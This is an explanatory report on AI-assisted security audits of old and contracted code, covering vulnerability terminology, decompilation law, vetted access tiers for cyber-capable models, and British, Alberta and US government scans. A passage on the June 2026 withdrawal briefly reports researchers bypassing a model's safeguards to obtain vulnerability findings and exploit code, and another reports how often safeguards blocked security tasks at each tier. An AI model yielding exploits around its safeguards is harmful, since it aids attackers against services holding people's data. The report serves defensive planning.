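# Auditing inherited and outsourced code with AI before attackers do

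## Old and outsourced code, and what an AI audit of it involves

In an AI code audit, a language model (a computer system trained on very large amounts of text and code) reads software and points to places where an attacker could get in. People then check the model's findings, usually with other tools, and fix the real flaws. The idea appeals most to organisations that depend on software they did not write. Governments, banks and hospitals run programs written by former employees, former contractors or outside volunteers, sometimes decades ago, and nobody has ever checked much of that code for security flaws. Since 2025, language models have been checking such code at a scale that human reviewers could not reach.

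### Who wrote the code, and who can change it

Suppose a regional authority runs a website where residents apply for housing benefit. The contractor that built it in 2006 has since closed, so the authority's small computing team maintains it. The program that decides who qualifies is inherited code, which is software that an organisation runs and must maintain after the people who wrote it have gone. In 2015 the authority added a payment module from a second firm, which still maintains it for an annual fee. The module is outsourced code, which a supplier writes or maintains for an organisation under contract. Both firms used existing software. The site's pages run on PHP, a programming language common on the web, and the site collects income records from the tax office through curl, a free program and code library for moving data across networks. PHP and curl are third-party components, meaning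 code from outside that developers build into a larger system. Both are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change them.

The authority is the owner of the whole system because it runs the system and is responsible for the service. If claimants' bank details leak, the authority is accountable whichever part leaked them. But a different party can repair each part. The authority's own team can change the eligibility program if someone there still understands it. Normally only the supplier can change the payment module, and the contract sets how quickly it must do so. A new version of curl has to come from its maintainer, the person or group who can change the software and release new versions, and who is often an unpaid volunteer. The authority could change its own copy of curl, but it would then have to reapply the change to every later version.

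Third-party components make up a large part of most systems, and some are older than the systems around them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that curl began as a project in late 1996 and has almost 180,000 lines of code. A committee paper published by CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, cites an industry estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of modern applications consist of open-source software or include some. Veracode's *Securing Public Sector Software in 2026* attributes 66 per cent of the most dangerous long-lived flaws in the public sector to third-party components, down from 70 per cent a year earlier. Veracode sells tools that search for such flaws, so its figure deserves some caution, but it is consistent with how people build software.

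### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and records

Every large program contains bugs, and most of them, such as a misaligned button, don't affect security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. On the benefits site, a stranger could damage confidentiality by reading a claimant's file, integrity by changing the account that receives the payment, and availability by knocking the site offline on payment day.

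An exploit is a working method, often a short program, that uses a vulnerability to do one of these things. Building an exploit has often been harder than finding the weakness. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it protects users only once they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before any patch exists, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. Security planners used to treat zero-days as exceptions. The security firm Mandiant now puts the mean time from patch to first exploitation at minus seven days, which Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reads as a sign that exploitation often comes a week before the patch. The average can include only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

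Owners, suppliers and maintainers need a common name for a flaw when they discuss it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *Terminology* defines the CVE ID as a unique identifier for one vulnerability, the CVE Record as the description that goes with it, and the CVE List as the catalogue of all records. A flaw in curl gets a single ID even if it affects a thousand products that share the code. Abandoned products can still receive records, with a tag to warn that no fix will come.

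Code written for a single customer mostly falls outside this system. The CVE Program tells the bodies that issue IDs not to assign them, as a rule, to products that were never publicly available. Whether a public website counts as publicly available is arguable, but the eligibility program has only ever run on the authority's own servers, and nobody else would need to act on a flaw in it. By comparing its system with the CVE List, the authority may learn of known flaws in PHP and curl, but it will learn almost nothing about its inherited code. Finding no matches for that code is very weak evidence that it is safe.

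The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual scale for rating how severe a vulnerability is. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above rated critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD rates only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so a weakness in curl gets the same score whether curl sits behind a public benefits site or on an isolated machine. If a maintainer withholds details, the NVD assumes the worst, and a flaw with no published details scores 10.0.

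Owners can also rely less on the National Vulnerability Database than they once did. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs it, reported that submissions of CVE records rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026 the agency has given priority to the records it considers most important and no longer promises to add severity scores and product lists to the rest.

### Three ways of searching code

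A rule-based scanner, also called a static analysis tool, examines code without running it and compares it with a list of known bad patterns. A simple rule might catch every use of a function that programmers have learned to avoid. A more elaborate one might follow text that a visitor types into a form and warn if it reaches the database unchecked. Scanners are fast and consistent, so an owner can run one over an entire system every night. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) also lists their limitations. Almost all of them produce some false warnings, and they usually cannot tell whether a weakness is a real vulnerability in its surroundings. They also have trouble with faults in authentication and access control. For example, a page on the benefits site might never check whether the person asking for a file is the claimant.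 That fault is hard for a scanner to find because the check is missing, and every line that is on the page may be ordinary.

Fuzzing tests a program while it runs. A fuzzer generates a huge number of inputs, many of them malformed, feeds them to the program one after another, and watches for a crash or another gross failure. When one occurs, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. Black and colleagues count this as a main benefit, since the developer gets an actual failing case to work from and not just a warning. The difficulty is getting deep enough into the program. In their example of a date field, the program rejects nearly all random text at once, and the code behind the field never runs. A fuzzer that knows the date format gets further, but takes more time and expertise to set up. Fuzzers also mostly watch for crashes, so they will miss the page that shows one claimant's file to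 another without crashing.

Language models read code as text, along with its comments and the names programmers chose, so they can respond to what the code seems meant to do. A model might notice that one page on a site does not check the claimant's identity when every other page does. The software that gives the model code to read, splits the work and collects the results is called the harness. It matters a great deal because a large system may not fit into a model's input in one piece. As Czarniak describes, data may enter a program in an unsafe form on line 10 and become safe on line 500, and a model that has lost track of line 500 will report a flaw that does not exist. Cutting the code into chunks makes such errors more likely. Czarniak was writing in July 2026 about models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the problem may have changed.

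Some suspected flaws are easier to confirm than others. If a flaw corrupts a program's memory, a harness can let the model write a test, run it in an isolated copy of the system and see whether the program crashes. Czarniak attributes the surge of AI discoveries in browsers and operating systems to this clear yes-or-no signal. Much of the software that organisations write for themselves fails in other ways. For example, whether a caseworker in one district should see files from another depends on the authority's policy, which may never have been written down. A model can flag the access, but someone who knows the service has to decide whether it should be allowed. Models also miss flaws without warning, so an audit that reports nothing does not show that the code is safe.

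Most owners will want all three methods and an inventory of third-party components to check against lists of known vulnerabilities. Curl's record suggests that models find bugs the older tools miss. Its developers had run scanners constantly and fuzzed the code for years before they turned to AI tools. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimates that the AI tools then led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these bugs became published CVEs, so the great majority were ordinary bugs. These are one maintainer's rough numbers for an unusually well-tested program, and an owner can't use them to predict what a model would find in an eligibility program from 2006 that nobody has ever fuzzed.

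All of these methods work best on source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Black and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can examine compiled programs as thoroughly, which matters to an owner whose supplier delivered only the compiled version.

### From candidate to installed patch

An AI audit goes through six stages between a model first flagging a possible flaw and the service becoming safer. Published figures may refer to any of these stages, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing which one it describes.

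| Stage | What has happened | On the benefits site |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A tool or model has reported a possible flaw, which nobody has checked | A model reports that one page may show files to the wrong person |
| Reviewed | A competent reviewer has examined the candidate and reached a verdict: real, false or duplicate | A tester studies the page and the code behind it |
| Confirmed | The reviewer has reproduced the flaw or otherwise judged it real | The tester opens one test account's file from another |
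| Reported | The finder has told the party able to fix it | The authority's team hears of it; for the payment module it would be the supplier, for curl the maintainer |
| Patched | That party has changed the code and released the change | The team adds the missing check and tests it |
| Installed | The owner has put the corrected version into service | The public site runs the new version |

Triage, the second stage, involves checking candidates, removing false and duplicate ones, and ranking the rest by severity. It is usually measured by the true positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers judged to be real flaws. If an audit produces 1,000 candidates and reviewers examine 200 and judge 150 to be real, the rate is 75 per cent. That rate may not hold for the other 800, because the reviewers may well have started with the candidates that looked most convincing. The definition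 of a true positive also varies. Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models, counts duplicates and findings that the maintainer declines to fix as true positives on the public dashboard of its scanning programme. It also keeps separate severity ratings from the model, the outside firm that reviewed the finding and the maintainer, which is sensible because the three can disagree.

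People who find flaws normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the details only after a fix or a set period. The risk during that period is rediscovery, in which someone else, possibly an attacker, finds the same flaw independently. Inherited code may have no outside maintainer, in which case the report goes to the owner's own staff, who have to write the patch themselves.

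The last stage, when owners install the patch, is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's dashboard records when a patch has landed "upstream", in the maintainer's own version of the software, but not how many owners then installed it. OpenAI made the same point in *Patch the Planet* (2026), when it launched a programme to help maintainers, writing that discovery by itself "does not protect users".

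### Why the matter became urgent in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had used automated tools on code for decades, but AI brought rapid change. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA concluded a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited preview of Claude Mythos, a model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. According to Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, government and industry immediately began considering what the model meant for cybersecurity, and the White House re-examined parts of its approach to AI.

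Many security researchers still had doubts, since so many AI-written reports had proved trivial or false. Then in October researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, which runs nearly 70 per cent of websites. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the flaws had existed for decades and would let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Officials in countries including the United States and Japan told site operators to install the patch or consider going offline, and some Wikipedia services shut down temporarily. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night on the update. An authority like the one with the benefits site would have been among them, with no say in when the news broke.

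Both flaws took a very complex chain of steps to exploit, and that kind of difficulty used to give defenders time. A month later, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, another language that large organisations depend on. Calif's researcher found it in about an hour and built an exploit in two more, and the computing cost less than $200, according to *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026). Oracle, which maintains Java, released a patch the same day and urged customers to install it, according to *AI is now finding bugs in the code* (TechSpot, 2026).

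Calif employs professionals, but Otto's *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Add-ons are far easier targets than PHP itself, but old public websites are full of them. By then, governments had begun to use the same kind of model on their own systems. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) reports that the British government ran a trial across 18 departments.

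## Who may scan the code, and who gets the strongest models

Before using a model to scan the benefits site's code, the authority has to know whether it may legally examine each part, because the right to run a program does not always include the right to reverse-engineer it.

### Permission to examine the code

Code written by the authority's own employees raises few ownership questions, since an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write. Ownership of the eligibility program is less clear because a contractor wrote it, and under British and American law a contractor usually keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. That contractor has closed, and in the United Kingdom a dissolved company's property, including copyright, generally passes to the Crown. The authority has maintained the program for years and probably has at least an implied licence to do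 so, so a lawsuit over a scan seems unlikely. Someone should still find the 2006 contract before an outside firm receives a copy of the code.

PHP and curl raise no such difficulty because they are open source. That makes public code a convenient place to start, and the British government began there in its trial. But testing that code on someone else's server requires the operator's permission, because laws against computer intrusion apply.

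The payment module is the main problem, because its supplier may have delivered only the compiled version, under a licence that forbids customers to analyse it. The authority could decompile the module, using a tool to turn the compiled version back into something like the source code. The law firm CMS, in *Decompilation, defences and copyright*, describes the result as a "quasi" version of the original, which programmers can amend and compile again. Decompiling copies the program and changes its form, and copyright law normally reserves both acts to the copyright holder.

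A Belgian public body decompiled a supplier's code anyway and won. SELOR, which recruited staff for the federal government, used a program from Top System. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice provides clarity on software decompilation by licensees* explains that the program combined tailor-made parts with Top System's standard framework. When a function in the framework proved defective, SELOR decompiled the code to switch it off, and Top System sued. The company lost in the first court and appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal referred the legal question to the EU Court of Justice.

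The Court ruled on 6 October 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect its operation, according to Reed Smith's *ECJ Top System ruling grants right to correct software errors*. It rejected Top System's argument that EU law allowed decompilation only to make programs work together, which is the purpose of Article 6 of the Software Directive. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the Court relied on Article 5(1), which exists so that purchasers can use a program for its intended purpose.

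The right has limits. Wiggin, another law firm, notes that a contract cannot ban the correction of errors but can govern how the purchaser does so. The purchaser may not reproduce the decompiled code or use it for anything except correcting errors. The Court also considers decompilation unnecessary if the purchaser can already get the source code by law or under the contract.

So the ruling supports an owner repairing a known fault much more clearly than one looking for unknown faults. The Court understood an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. A payment module can process every payment correctly and still have a weakness that a thief could use. The authority could argue that a module that exposes bank details does not serve its intended purpose, which seems reasonable. But SELOR already knew about its fault, so a broad AI search with no particular fault in view would stretch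 the ruling further. Uploading decompiled code to a model provider also makes another copy, which might breach the limit on reproduction.

A 2009 version has since replaced the 1991 directive that the Court interpreted, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) describes the relevant provisions as substantively identical, so the ruling carries over. The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the United Kingdom had left the EU's legal system. British copyright law also allows a contract to bar users from correcting errors, so an authority in Manchester may have weaker rights than one in Antwerp.

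The United States has no equivalent ruling, though researchers there face less legal danger than they once did. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-intrusion charges over good-faith security research, meaning research that aims to find or fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. In October 2024 the Library of Congress renewed for three years a copyright exemption that lets such researchers get past technical locks on software if they lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's operator. The Justice Department can change its policy without Congress, and the policy does not stop private companies from suing. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a licence term against reverse engineering even though copyright law alone might have allowed it. An American owner who decompiles a supplier's module may therefore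 break the contract without committing a crime.

### What a contract can settle in advance

An owner can avoid most of these arguments by negotiating the right clauses, preferably before signing or at renewal, when the supplier wants something in return.

A source access clause gives the owner the source code or a right to inspect it. The clause should also cover outside reviewers and AI providers. A contract from 2015, like the one for the payment module, is unlikely to mention them, and a duty to keep the supplier's code confidential could then prevent the owner from uploading it to an AI provider.

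Under an escrow clause, an independent agent holds a copy of the source code and releases it if a specified event occurs, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. Escrow protects against what happened to the eligibility program, whose author disappeared. It usually gives no right to scan the code before such an event. The deposited code may also be useless if nobody has checked that it is current and compiles into the product the owner runs.

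An audit right lets the owner test the software, appoint someone else to test it, or see the results of the supplier's own tests. For a module with fifty customers, one scan by the supplier makes more sense than fifty by the customers, although the customers then depend on the supplier to report fully. The audit clause should set out who receives the findings and how quickly the supplier must fix any flaws. The owner should agree these terms before the scan, because knowing about a flaw can create a legal duty to act on it.

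### What leaves the building

Source code often contains passwords, access keys, the addresses of internal servers, and comments about problems programmers meant to fix. Old test files may hold real claimants' records. If the owner uploads the code without first removing this material, it all goes to the model provider. The model's replies, which describe where the code is weak, also pass through the provider's systems.

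Strong models can come with conditions that make it harder to control who sees the code. For customers who want fewer restrictions on security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires the company to retain their data, unless they have an exemption for internal use. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so an Anthropic employee may read part of an exchange. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. A public body whose rules forbid outside storage would need one of these arrangements, or a weaker model on its own machines.

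A leak at CISA shows that such material can escape without any AI provider's involvement. A contractor published dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public code repository on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that the repository, named "Private CISA", held 844 megabytes of sensitive data and stayed public for almost six months. One file contained administrator credentials for three of the agency's cloud servers, and another listed plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems.

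The security firm GitGuardian, which scans public code for exposed secrets, noticed the leaked credentials before CISA did and sent nine automated alerts, which nobody at CISA answered. Its researcher then tried the contractor and an official channel meant for flaws in other people's products, and on 15 May asked the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity for help. CISA acknowledged the journalist's message quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other secrets. According to CISA, its logs indicated that nobody had used the credentials outside its own systems and that no customer or mission data had leaked. The agency's account was unusually frank, and in it the agency admitted that its incident plan had not covered GitHub.

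An audit gives more contractors copies of the same kind of material, although the contractor in this case was not auditing code. Before anyone outside receives its code, an owner can search it for passwords and keys and cancel any it finds, since deleting a password from the latest version usually leaves it in older ones. The owner should also test how fast it can replace its keys. CISA, which advises others on security, could not replace its own quickly.

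The list of findings needs at least as much protection as the code, because an attacker who steals a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws doesn't have to search for them. On a large old system, some of those flaws may stay open for months. An owner can limit the list to the people who triage and repair, keep it out of ordinary email and ticketing systems, and delete working exploits once a tester has confirmed the flaw. Anthropic can prove what it has found without revealing it by posting a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of a report, on its public ledger. If the company later publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

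### Which models an owner can get

An owner may not need special access to review its own source code. Anthropic tells customers that its generally available models can review code, patch known issues and help triage security alerts. Access restrictions matter more when the work resembles an attack, such as when a tester asks a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because it had no safeguards strong and precise enough to block attacks while permitting defensive work. Roughly 50 organisations received the preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, across more than 15 countries. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Few regional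 authorities would have qualified. On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. The public received Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a small group of partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer.

Access has widened since. Anthropic's Claude Security product now runs its scans on Mythos 5 and returns the findings, so customers don't use the model directly. In October the company also reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers.

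| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
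| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the access levels on one model, Claude Opus 5.5. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 security tasks at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and with Red Team Access they blocked none. With Red Team Access the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Defense Access is still the sensible choice for the benefits authority, which needs to check flaws and has no reason to build attack tools. To get it, the authority must verify its identity and tighten its account security. If it wants an outside firm to attack the site, that firm must apply in its own name and get separate approval for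 work on customers' systems.

Ordinary approval under these terms covers an organisation's "own" code, products and infrastructure, and independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* quotes similar wording for Claude Security, which scans "code you own". The payment module runs on the authority's infrastructure, but the code belongs to the supplier, so it is unclear whether the module counts as the authority's own. An organisation in this position should get written answers from both the supplier and the model provider.

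OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) introduced a specialised model in May. The Decoder, a technology news site, described three levels of access: the public model with normal restrictions, a version with relaxed filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised simulated attacks. OpenAI has released newer models since then. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these schemes give AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic's terms support this, since the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

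### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can also withdraw access. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one.

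Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 100 security experts and executives also asked the government to lift the order, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

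The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, first to a set of US organisations, while international partners waited. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longest of the bodies whose cases became public. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but Techzine reports that the agency may use it only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Some early partners kept the older preview throughout, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

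For a foreign government, the interruption could last three weeks or three months depending on the model, and good conduct did little to shorten it. A commentator for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat, so it shut out allied defenders and did nothing about American criminals. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option," in remarks quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Signing up with a second American company is only a partial answer, because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the US government's request.

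How much losing the model harms an audit depends on what the owner was using it for. A three-week delay matters little when scanning code that has gone unchecked for twenty years. Losing the model halfway through triage is worse, because the owner has a list of possible holes and fewer ways to check them. A team that relied on the model to test patches may have to release them with less assurance. Anthropic's own comparison suggests that weaker models would find many of the same flaws, although the company also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. An owner can measure the gap by running two models on the same sample of code before committing to either.

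A government that depends on a foreign model should keep its code, candidate findings and review notes in its own systems, and use a harness that works with more than one model. At least one of those models should run on its own machines, where no foreign order can switch it off. Many of the strongest models that can be run this way are Chinese, and some governments will not want to use them on their code.

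## How the UK, Alberta and US governments scanned their own code

By July 2026, three governments had used language models to scan their own code. Britain began with code that was already public, Alberta scanned all the code its provincial government owns, and the US agency CISA scanned federal code that it had not publicly identified. They also disclosed very different amounts. Britain published a count of its findings, and Alberta published a count of lines of code. Unnamed people told a news agency that CISA had found a large number of flaws.

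### Britain's hackathons on public code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the British programme as a series of weekly in-person hackathons. Nine government organisations took part over a month, with help from NCSC specialists and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute had found models improving very quickly at security tasks in artificial settings. The Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that a high score in those settings does not necessarily mean a model will find real vulnerabilities or help anyone fix them.

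The teams scanned only public code. The British government encourages departments to publish their source code unless they have a specific reason not to, and code goes through considerable scrutiny before publication. Departments could therefore send it to a model provider with little further review, and they avoided most of the permission and leakage problems that owners of private code face. They also had a reason to hurry, since attackers can scan the same code with the same models.

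The choice of published code limits how far the results apply to other owners' software. Published code is the part of a government's software that people have already checked most carefully. Nobody prepared the benefits authority's eligibility program for publication, and the people who wrote it in 2006 may have left passwords in it. An owner might reasonably expect more flaws per line in code like that, but the British figures don't show whether that is true.

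The centre gave the teams access to models, let them build their own harnesses, and each week built on whatever had worked best. It has published short descriptions of three designs.

One team put each repository, the store of a program's code and change history, through a chain of six AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with some freedom to choose them. The agents, named triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary, each read and challenged the work of the one before. In one case the chain downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place, which a rule-based scanner would struggle to do. People still decided what to escalate. A team member checked every line, rechecked that the weakness was exposed, and handled the false positives.

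A second team ran ordinary scanners before giving the code to any model. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys, Trivy for known vulnerabilities in third-party components, Semgrep for risky patterns in source code, and Hadolint for mistakes in the files that describe how to package a program. The team combined their output into a ranked document. A model then used the entries as leads while reading the source code itself, along with two public reference lists of common weaknesses, OWASP and CWE. Further agents checked whether several findings could combine into one route of attack. This matters because scanners rate each flaw separately, but an attacker can sometimes join two minor flaws into a serious one. A final stage assessed whether each finding was viable.

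Another department, which had already audited hundreds of its services, wrote five Claude Skills so that it could repeat the exercise. Skills are packages of instructions that a Claude model loads when a task needs them, and each of the five covered one area of the audit. Anyone in the department could then run the same checks on any repository. Using the same checks helps an owner compare this year's audit with last year's, or one supplier's code with another's, but any gap in the instructions will affect the audit of every repository.

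### What the 407 findings include

The participants made 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could let an attacker get past a login, read data or run commands on a government machine from outside. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and the centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw was in old automation attached to the repository of a key digital service, rather than in the service the public uses. The automation was the kind of script that tests and deploys code when programmers propose a change. It treated text that any outsider could submit as safe, so a stranger could have executed commands on the machine that ran it. An attacker might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the repository. Owners easily forget such scripts when they list what to audit, because the public never sees them and the people who wrote them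 may have left long ago.

The centre's 407 findings were not necessarily new or repaired flaws. Departments already knew about some of them and had other safeguards in place. Departments then validated and repaired findings through their usual procedures, so some may still have been unconfirmed when the centre counted them. The centre did not publish a breakdown by severity, the number of findings that proved false or the number of repositories scanned. Without the number of repositories, nobody can work out the rate of findings per repository.

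Press reports tended to simplify the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The centre itself says only the critical weaknesses were all fixed, and otherwise that departments patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. That is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it probably left some lesser findings open.

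The models cost £13,000 in tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge. That excludes the time of the people who built the harnesses and checked the results. The centre's description suggests that their time was the scarcer resource. Agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them. Badly scoped runs used tokens on code that hardly mattered and left more findings for security staff who were already stretched. Teams kept the load manageable by choosing targets carefully and filtering out low-confidence findings before a person looked at them.

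British officials have stressed speed of discovery more than any other benefit. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference in June that models were finding vulnerabilities in government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The coordination centre states that every finding still had to go through the normal process of prioritising, reviewing and patching, which still depends on people.

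### Does the harness matter more than the model?

The centre claims that the design of a scan matters more than the choice of model, which is its most useful point for an owner with a small budget. Its teams got their strongest results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. It also says that, with good design, many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. If so, the benefits authority does not need to wait for access to Mythos 5.

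The evidence for this is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The hackathons were not a controlled comparison, because teams worked on different code with different tools, and presumably with different levels of skill. A team could have done well because its repositories held more flaws. The centre also published no results by model or by design. The claim about models rests on the AI Security Institute's research, which the centre says the hackathons confirmed. That claim also fits Anthropic's own comparison of models in June.

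The claim also applies only to scanning code, not to proving that a flaw is exploitable or following an attack through several systems, where a stronger model may have more of an advantage. The centre reports that the best findings still relied heavily on human experts, who broke the problem down and knew the wider context. An owner who saves money on the model should probably spend it on such experts.

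The centre planned a second phase with more departments, additional models and closed-source code. The 18-department trial that iTnews reported, which found more than 1,300 flaws, covers twice as many bodies and looks like a continuation of the same work. Without knowing how much code each department submitted and whether officials counted flaws the same way both times, we can't conclude from the two counts that later models or closed code led to more flaws per department.

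The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a related British test, a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud research platform. Owners need to check settings as well as code, because the benefits site could have flawless code and still leak every claimant's file if someone had set its database to accept connections from the internet.

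### Alberta's scan of 466 million lines

Alberta's scan was much larger and covered code closer to the sort that most owners worry about. The Canadian province's Ministry of Technology and Innovation maintains the systems of all 27 provincial ministries, about 1,280 applications in 3,400 repositories. These systems hold tax records, procurement data and social services case files, and most of the code had never had a systematic security review. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how an internal team that the ministry set up in 2025 used Claude models to scan 466 million lines in about 20 hours.

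Around 50 agents worked in parallel, using Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These models were publicly available, unlike the restricted Mythos. For each repository, the agents ran a rules engine that flagged known bad patterns. They then reviewed the flags and cited the exact file and line for each finding so that developers could check it. The agents also looked for weaknesses in infrastructure and deployment, and for gaps in the documentation.

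Alberta ran its rules engine before its model, much like the British team that ran scanners first. But the British model used the scanners' output as leads and then read the source itself, while Anthropic describes Alberta's model as reviewing what the rules engine flagged. A flaw that no rule could match, such as the missing identity check on the benefits site, might therefore never reach the model. Anthropic does report that the scan found issues that traditional automated tools had missed. Perhaps the model noticed them while reading the code around a flag, or perhaps the rules were better than those of the older tools, but the published description is too short to tell.

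The speed also suggests that the models did not study every line closely. Scanning 466 million lines in 20 hours with 50 agents is about 130 lines a second for each agent. A rules engine can easily work at that pace, and the models could then have concentrated on the parts it flagged. If so, the rules covered all 466 million lines, but the models examined an unknown, smaller number.

Lines of code are an awkward measure of how much software a government has written. Alberta's applications average about 364,000 lines each, roughly twice the size of curl, and few provincial permit or subsidy systems would need that much original code. The repositories probably include copies of third-party components and automatically generated code, so provincial employees probably did not write all 466 million lines. The copied and generated code is still worth scanning because it can also contain flaws.

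The team estimates that this kind of review could otherwise have taken around six and a half years. Neither Anthropic nor the province says how many reviewers the team assumed. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 800 working years to get through the code, so the estimate must be based on either a very large staff or a lighter review with conventional tools. It gives a sense of the scale of the work but can't be used to calculate savings.

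### What Alberta repaired, and what it did not count

After the scan, Claude Code could often write a fix, test it and build the corrected program. If a system had no automated tests, it wrote those first. Where the code was too old or tangled to patch efficiently, the ministry had the tool rebuild the system in a more modern language, in some cases within four or five days. Engineers reviewed and approved every patch before it went out.

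Neither Anthropic's account nor the province's announcement gives the number of flaws the scan reported, the number engineers confirmed, the number they fixed or the time they needed. The 20 hours cover only the scan. An owner planning a similar project could use these figures to estimate how fast agents can scan a large body of code, but not how many reviewers to hire.

Both documents are also promotional. Anthropic sells the models, and the province was presenting itself as an example to other governments. According to BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government*, the publicity came at a convenient time for Anthropic, shortly after the June export controls. There is no particular reason to doubt that the scan took place as described, but the publicity leaves out the numbers needed to judge how good the scan was.

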